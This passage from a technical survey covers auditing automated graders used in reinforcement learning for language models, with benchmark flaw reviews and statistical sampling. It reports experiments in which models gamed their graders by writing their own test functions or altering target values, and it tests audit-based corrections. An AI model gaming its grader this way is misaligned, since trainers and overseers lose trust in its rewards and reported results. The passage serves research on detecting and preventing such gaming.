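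The extra tests are still useful for forming strata. Before any training, the study drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. It marked 77 of the 250 training tasks as leaky on this basis. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. If the shares of truly wrong programs differed as much, an auditor following Neyman's rule would sample accepted programs from leaky tasks about 3.5 times as densely as the rest.

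The unmarked tasks would still need some labels. Across the three models, three tasks showed no leak before training, yet more than half of their rewarded programs later failed the extra tests. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these tasks only one to four times in 16 attempts, and even four programs that all pass the extra tests are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 60%.

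### Reviewing only the problems that models fail

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from GitHub issues, in which a model's fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised.

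The labels are therefore unusually good. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems (82 of 138). In 49 problems the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that the description doesn't mention. In 26 they were too wide, checking for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining 7 had other problems. One narrow test imports a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never gives that name, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails immediately. One wide test covers three separate bugs, although the description mentions only one.

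The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the 138 problems were not a random sample. They were chosen because o3 often failed them, and a test that rejects correct fixes makes models fail, so the sample favors problems with flawed tests. The review establishes that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, have a serious flaw. The true share could be as high as 88.8% if all 362 unreviewed problems were flawed too. Flaws are very unlikely in problems that o3 solved consistently, but the review has no labels for those problems to show how unlikely.

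A modest random sample of the unreviewed problems would have allowed the engineers to estimate the total number of flawed problems, not just a lower bound. Suppose they had reviewed a random 50 of the 362 and found 3 flawed. Each of those 50 would represent 7.24 problems, so the estimated total would be 82 + 22, or 104 of 500 (20.8%), with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

Like the SWE-Gym audit's 55%, the 59.4% is a share of problems, not of outputs, so it can't be used to calculate the grader's recall. If a model wrote a correct fix for every problem, and the tests for the 82 flawed problems rejected all of its fixes while the other tests accepted them, recall would be 418/500, or 83.6%. If the tests for the flawed problems rejected only half, recall would be 91.8%. Estimating recall requires labels on individual fixes that the tests rejected.

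Choosing problems by failure also misses tests that are too lenient, because wrong fixes pass them and the problems look solved. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker searched for such cases. It found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. These figures are also shares of tasks. They show that a wrong patch can pass but don't measure how often a model being trained would write one.

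The choice of model also affects which problems are selected for review. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and takes this as a sign that the model had seen information about the fixes during training. Reviewing only the problems that GPT-5.2 failed would have missed those 31, although their tests were just as flawed.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a further review, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Only those 286 were examined further. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, engineers judged 249 to be broken,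 with five engineers reviewing each task.

| Review | Tasks in the benchmark | Reviewed closely | Judged flawed | Share of those reviewed | Share of the benchmark, at least | Share of the benchmark, at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% | 88.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% | 88.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% | 94.9% |

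In the second review, OpenAI divided by all 731 tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. That is a better denominator than the first review's 138, but the estimate assumes that the filter missed nothing. If the filter caught only 80% of the broken tasks, the 249 broken tasks the engineers found would imply a total of about 311, or 43% of the benchmark. Reviewing a random 50 of the 445 unflagged tasks would have tested the assumption. If none were broken, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the filter had missed no more than about 26 tasks, which would add at most 3.5 percentage points to the estimate.

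The second review had two advantages over the first. The filter looked for lenient tests as well as strict ones, and the engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis. The engineers named low test coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Judging the tasks first partly avoids the problem in the scanner audit, but the engineers worked only on flagged tasks and could have guessed that a flaw was likely.

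Both reviews began with cases that looked suspicious, and error rates among such cases can differ greatly from those elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi report that one model-based grader, which works without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. An audit of only the hardest quarter would give a false rejection rate about 80 times that of the easiest quarter.

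### Auditing only rejected answers

The 38.5% that Xu and colleagues found in the TinyV paper also comes from an audit of one side. It is a share of rejected answers (87,000 of 226,000), but the abstract calls it a share of "model-generated responses". This wording appeared in the first version, posted in May 2025, and remains in the second version and in the paper's listing at ICML, a machine learning conference. Gupta and Joshi's survey correctly describes the figure as a share of rejected responses.

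The difference depends on how many answers the grader accepted. Rule-based mathematics graders rarely accept a wrong answer, and Gupta and Joshi put their precision at 99% or more. Assuming 99%, the same 87,000 wrongly rejected answers lead to very different figures at different pass rates:

| Pass rate | Accepted answers | Wrongly rejected, share of rejected answers | Wrongly rejected, share of all answers | Wrongly rejected, share of correct answers | Recall |
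|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 56,500 | 38.5% | 30.8% | 61% | 39% |
| 50% | 226,000 | 38.5% | 19.2% | 28% | 72% |
| 80% | 904,000 | 38.5% | 7.7% | 9% | 91% |

The abstract's wording would be accurate only if the grader had accepted no answers. The audit estimates the share of rejected answers that are correct, which is normally the part of the recall calculation that requires the most labels. If the grader has near-perfect precision, the only other number needed is the count of accepted answers, which is available from the training log without labeling. Auditing only rejected answers is therefore a reasonable way to estimate the recall of a strict answer matcher. It would be a poor way to estimate the recall of a unit-test suite, since many of the programs the suite accepts can be wrong.

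Cai and colleagues make this kind of audit part of training. Their revision of May 2026 describes an "appeals" mechanism, in which a small language model helps to estimate the false negative rate. The estimate follows the model being trained as its answers change, but the small model's errors distort the recall estimate in the same way as the labelling errors discussed earlier. In the running example, an appeals model that recognised all 1,900 correct rejected outputs but also approved 5% of the wrong ones would put recall at 38% instead of 67.8%. People labelling a random sample of its approvals would find that about 71% of them were mistaken.

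Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, whose second look changes the rewards themselves. By default, they call it only after the rule-based grader has rejected an answer, so it can add acceptances but never remove one. This cannot lower recall, but it may lower precision. With the same hypothetical 5% error rate, the combined grader in the running example would accept 5,900 correct outputs and 5,655 wrong ones, and precision would drop from 80% to 51%. Any later audit should put answers accepted only on the second look in their own stratum, because their error rate can be far higher than that of answers the rule-based grader accepted directly.

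## Training experiments that audit a sample of accepted outputs

Audit labels can change training as well as measure the grader. TinyV uses them this way when it rechecks rejected answers. A stricter check can also examine some accepted outputs during training, and the trainer can lower the reward of any that are wrong. Experiments from 2026 show that this can stop a model from learning to game its grader. They also show that the audits that correct training best can give misleading estimates of the grader's precision.

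### Why the training log cannot replace audit labels

The proof by Moya and colleagues that a training log cannot reveal wrong acceptances compares two hypothetical runs. Both use the same starting model, prompts, grader and random numbers. In one run, every output that the grader accepts is correct. In the other, some accepted outputs are wrong. The argument has three steps:

1. Both runs start from the same model, so their logs agree at the start.
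2. If the logs agree up to some step, both runs draw the same prompt and the same output next. The grader returns the same verdict, because its verdict depends only on the prompt and the output. Both models then receive the same update, so the logs still agree after that step.
3. The logs therefore agree to the end, and any program that reads only the log reaches the same conclusion about both runs.

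If the program raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the run without errors, and if it raises none, it misses the errors in the other run.

Even if a trainer knows that some accepted outputs are wrong, the log does not identify them. Two runs with identical logs can both contain wrong acceptances but differ on whether a particular output is among them, so any method of predicting from the log whether that output is wrong will fail at least half the time in one of the runs. The log also gives the trainer no guaranteed way to reduce wrong acceptances without losing correct ones. It would be the same if the correct and wrong accepted outputs were swapped, so an adjustment that removes wrong outputs in one case would remove correct ones in the other.

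These limits apply to methods that use only the log. A designer may also know something about the task, such as that a valid program never overwrites its own tests. That knowledge rules out some of the hypothetical cases, so the proof may no longer apply.

Audit labels are another source of outside knowledge. To push the model away from wrong acceptances, the trainer needs their gradient, the direction of parameter change that makes them more likely. Moya and colleagues estimate this gradient from a random audit. Each wrong output found contributes its gradient divided by its inclusion probability, and each audited correct output contributes zero. The trainer then divides the sum by the number of outputs in the batch. Like any Horvitz–Thompson estimate, this one is right on average only if every accepted output has some chance of being audited. A single estimate is noisy and may push the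 model the wrong way.

One experiment tested the correction on a model with half a billion parameters that had to replace digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so a model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the audit covered every accepted output, and 95.2% when each accepted output had a one-in-four chance of an audit. The task is very simple and the auditors' labels were perfect, so the result shows that partial audits can work but is weak evidence of how often they will.

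### How an audit changes a GRPO update

Because GRPO scores each output relative to the others in its group, the effect of a wrongly accepted output depends on how many others the grader accepts. If the grader accepts one output in a group of 16, that output gets an advantage of 3.75. If it accepts eight, each gets 0.97, and if it accepts 15, each gets 0.25. Catching a wrong output therefore changes the update most when the grader accepted few others in its group.

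Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used this fact to decide which outputs to audit in two coding environments where models had already begun to game the tests.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Task | solve a programming problem | combine given numbers to reach a target |
| How the model games the grader | writes its own test function, which the grader runs | changes the target in its solution file |
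| Stricter check | the problem's real tests | compares the answer with the original numbers and target |
| Outputs per training step | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Share gaming the grader at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Reward if accepted | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward if rejected but well-formed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of accepted outputs audited | 33% | 28% |

Each run continued training for 40 steps. The stricter check was practical to run on every output, so Li and colleagues knew the true rate of gaming throughout, but the trainer used only labels from the audited outputs.

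A trainer who catches a wrong output also has to choose its new reward. Giving it the same reward as a rejected output can leave the model with nothing to learn. Suppose a LeetCode group contains four wrong accepted outputs and twelve rejected ones. If the trainer catches all four and gives them 0.5, the reward for a rejected output, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. This group then stops moving the model towards the trick but does not move it away.

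Li and colleagues instead set the reward as far below the rejection reward as the acceptance reward is above it, which gives 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code. In the group above, this reverses the sign of every advantage. When they audited the eight groups with the fewest acceptances at each LeetCode step, gaming in the last ten steps was 46% with the ordinary rejection reward and 0.04% with the lower one. They ran each setting once.

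### Reweighting the reward of a caught output

An audit that checks only 28% of accepted outputs misses most of the wrong ones. A trainer can compensate by punishing each caught output more heavily, using Horvitz–Thompson weighting on the change in reward. Let *a* be the reward for acceptance, *c* the reward that a full audit would give a wrong output, and *p* the chance that the audit selects it. A caught output then receives

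*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*p*

Its average reward is correct, because (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × [*a* + (*c* − *a*)/*p*] = *c*. In Countdown-Code, the formula gives 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94, compared with 1.2 for an accepted output that is not audited.

If GRPO only subtracts the group mean, the reweighted rewards produce the same average update as a full audit, since sums and means carry averages through unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this property, because the caught output's extreme reward also inflates the standard deviation that the trainer divides by. Consider a Countdown-Code group of eight with four wrong accepted outputs and four rejected ones:

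| Result of the audit | Advantage of caught outputs | Advantage of uncaught wrong outputs | Advantage of rejected outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reweighted, none caught (27% of audits) | none | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| Reweighted, one caught (42% of audits) | −2.42 | +0.59 | +0.17 |
| Full audit, all four caught | −0.94 | none | +0.94 |

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.47, however negative the reward. A reward of −5.94 brings the advantage close to that limit, so most of the extra penalty meant to make up for the uncaught outputs is lost. The three uncaught outputs still have a positive advantage. Li and colleagues added up the advantages of the wrong outputs over all possible audits and divided by the group size. The result was +0.016 with reweighting and −0.468 with a full audit, so the "unbiased" correction gives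 almost no average push against gaming here. In training runs, gaming in the last ten steps was 19% with division by the standard deviation and under 1% without it.

In the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) propose a way round the problem, which Li and colleagues describe and test. The trainer audits whole groups at random. For each audited group, it calculates the normalised advantages twice, once from the grader's verdicts and once from the audit labels, and divides the difference by the audit probability. Because this division comes after the normalisation, the average is again the same as for a full audit.

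In the group above, with an audit probability of 28%, a wrong output's advantage is +0.94 when the trainer skips the group and −5.75 when it audits it. The expected advantage is −0.94, as it should be, but the standard deviation is 3.0, more than three times the size of the average.

### Which audits stopped the gaming

Li and colleagues' own method sorts the groups in a batch by the number of accepted outputs, then audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest, until the budget runs out. The update is biased because the method does not reweight, and gaming in groups with many accepted outputs goes uncorrected. The table compares this method with the alternatives in Countdown-Code, all using the reward of −0.8 or its reweighted equivalent.

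| What the trainer audits | Seeds | Gaming, last ten steps | Held-out accuracy relative to fewest-first | Labels used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Groups with fewest acceptances first | 3 | under 1% | (baseline) | 1,393–1,403 |
| Whole groups in random order | 1 | 50.1% | 5.3 points lower | 2,368 |
| Single outputs at random, reweighted rewards | 3 | under 1% | 6.1–11.8 points lower | 1,225–1,355 |
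| Whole groups at random, reweighted advantages | 3 | 0.4–2.2% | 8.0–11.5 points lower | 1,429 in the first seed |
| Every accepted output | 3 | under 2% | from 2.1 points higher to 2.2 lower | 4,931–5,089 |

A seed is a repeat of the run with different random draws, and held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on 1,000 test problems the model did not train on. The runs with reweighted rewards did not divide them by the standard deviation, because doing so would bias them.

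Random audits without reweighting failed because they left too many wrong outputs with a high reward. On LeetCode, they failed in all three seeds. Gaming in the last ten steps was 36–52% when groups were audited in random order and 46–56% when single outputs were audited at random, compared with 53% in a run without audits. Fewest-first audits cut it to 0.16% or less under the same budget rule, using about half as many labels as the random audits. The budget was a fixed share of accepted outputs, so fewer labels were used as gamed acceptances disappeared.

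Both reweighted methods stopped most of the gaming in Countdown-Code, but the resulting models solved fewer problems. On a fixed batch, the full audit produces exactly the update that the reweighted methods produce on average, and its models were about as accurate as those from fewest-first audits. The loss in accuracy must therefore come from the variation around that average, though Li and colleagues could not identify which part of the variation causes it. Dividing by the standard deviation does not explain the gap either, since fewest-first audits did even better on the training problems without it.

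Another run supports this explanation. Li and colleagues kept the reweighted advantages but gave groups with fewer accepted outputs a higher audit probability, which reduced the variance. Held-out accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within 1.2 points of fewest-first. However, they set those probabilities using the stricter check's labels on a separate set of 5,250 accepted outputs, and did not count these labels in the run's budget of 1,498.

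The accuracy loss did not appear in LeetCode, where reweighting the advantages stopped gaming in two of three seeds, left a 3.4% gaming rate in the third, and produced models about as accurate as those from fewest-first audits. But accuracy is a weak test in that environment because it can miss gaming. After random-order audits, models gamed the grader on 49–62% of held-out problems, compared with at most 0.3% after fewest-first audits, yet both groups solved about the same share of problems.

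Audits can also be too small to work. In LeetCode, fewest-first audits of 10% of accepted outputs left gaming above 40% in both seeds, while audits of 20% cut it below 0.3%. Li and colleagues could often predict such outcomes before training. They applied each audit design to about 1,000 prompts from the starting model and added up the advantages that would go to wrong outputs. They predicted that gaming would nearly vanish if the total was negative and persist if it was positive. These predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance.

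The sign of the total was more informative than its size. One design made the total more negative than fewest-first audits did, but its run ended with 48% gaming, compared with 31% for fewest-first audits. A trainer can therefore use the total from a frozen log to discard designs that would probably fail, but it is not a reliable way to rank the rest.

Li and colleagues also tested Moya and colleagues' correction in Countdown-Code. The original version made the model collapse within one step, so they had to adapt it. With the adapted version, gaming rose to 65%. This shows that success on the digit task does not carry over easily, though it does not directly test the original method. The correction leaves the reward for gaming in place and is meant to outweigh it, whereas the other methods lower that reward.

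These experiments covered two environments, models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and only 40 training steps, all after gaming had appeared. Several comparisons rest on one seed. The experiments also treated the stricter check as always right. In the MBPP audit of the previous section, more than half of the accepted programs that the stricter suite rejected were correct, and this training method would have penalized each of them.

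### Sampling to correct and sampling to estimate

Labels from fewest-first audits give a biased estimate of the grader's precision, because these audits favour the groups where gaming is most common. During the first five steps in LeetCode, when the models were still similar, fewest-first audits found gaming in 55–63% of their labels, while audits in random order found it in 44–46%. Treating those rates as the share of accepted outputs that are wrong would put the grader's precision at 38–45% from the fewest-first audits and 54–56% from the random ones. The random estimate is much closer to the truth.

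Weights can't correct the fewest-first estimate, because the groups that remain when the budget runs out have no chance of being audited. As with an audit of the most suspicious outputs, the trainer has to reserve some labels for a random sample of the rest.

In the running example, suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 accepted outputs come from groups with few acceptances and that 400 of those are wrong. Of the other 4,000, 600 are wrong. An auditor who uses all 400 labels on the first set will estimate precision at about 60%, when it is 80%. If the auditor instead uses 300 labels there and 100 on a random sample of the rest, each label counts as 3.3 outputs in the first set and 40 in the second. The estimate is then right on average, with a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.0 points for a simple random sample of 400 accepted outputs. The estimate is noisier, but three-quarters of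 the labels go where they change training most.

Even with random audits, the grader's precision can change from step to step as the model trains. The fewest-first runs in Countdown-Code used about 1,400 labels over 40 steps, or 35 per step. If those had been independent random draws, the standard error of precision at a single step would have been about 8.5 percentage points when half of the acceptances were wrong. Auditing whole groups would give a larger standard error, because outputs in a group tend to share errors. Pooling the steps gives a narrower interval, but the estimate is then an average over models whose gaming fell from a quarter of outputs to almost none.

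The two aims also help explain a disagreement about which groups to audit. Li and colleagues report that Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman favour groups with more accepted outputs. Sakib and colleagues did no training. They used a fixed set of attempts at software engineering tasks and aimed to reproduce the update of a full audit with as little variance as possible. A group with many accepted outputs has many rewards that an audit might change, so skipping it can add a large error to the estimated update. This is probably why they audit such groups more, much as Neyman allocation assigns more labels to large strata.

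Li and colleagues wanted to stop the gaming. The important groups for this are those with few acceptances, where an uncaught wrong output has the largest advantage. An audit can skip the other groups as long as training still discourages gaming overall.

The difference in aim may not be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of the reweighted advantages, the probabilities still fell as the number of acceptances rose. The best allocation for estimating an update may therefore depend on how wrong acceptances are spread across groups, which can differ between software engineering tasks and the two environments they used. A trainer can check this on a frozen, fully labelled batch before choosing a rule.

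### Correcting rewards with estimated error rates

A trainer can also use an audit's estimates without relabelling individual outputs. Cai and colleagues replace each verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, with

corrected reward = (verdict − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With the running example's recall of 67.8% and false positive rate of 1.1%, an accepted output gets a reward of about 1.48 and a rejected one about −0.016. Correct outputs then earn 1 on average and wrong ones earn 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The reward formula divides by Youden's index, which is small for a poor grader, so the rewards become large and noisy. Their alternative needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies the update from each accepted output by that rate, here 0.32, and from each rejected output by the rate minus 1, here −0.68.

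Neither correction works if the trainer applies it before GRPO normalises the rewards. Subtracting one constant from every reward in a group and dividing by another doesn't change their relative spacing, so normalisation cancels the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalisation.

They estimate the false negative rate with their appeals mechanism, which rechecks a random fraction of the rejected answers. They divide the number of overturned rejections by that fraction and treat every accepted answer as correct. In tests on four models and six mathematics benchmarks, training with the alternative correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training with the rule-based grader alone. Accepting the overturned answers without the correction raised the average for only one of the four models.

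The theory behind the corrections assumes that all correct outputs have the same chance of rejection and all wrong outputs the same chance of acceptance. Under that assumption, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average and differs from the corrected one only in being shorter, so the measured gains must come from something else, such as less noise or an interaction with GRPO's normalisation. This also suggests that a trainer does not need a very precise estimate of recall. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong error rates, the version that uses only the false negative rate performed about the same, but the version with the denominator got worse as the assumed rates rose.

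Another test made the chance of a wrong rejection depend on the format of the answer, 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The corrections still helped. Average accuracy was 31–32% with them, 18% without them, and 20% before training.

Gaming violates the assumption more severely, because the grader accepts one kind of wrong output almost every time. In the running example, such an output would receive a corrected reward of 1.48, the same as a correct accepted one. From an estimated error rate, the trainer can work out how many acceptances are wrong but not which ones to penalise, so stopping a particular trick still requires audit labels on outputs that use it.
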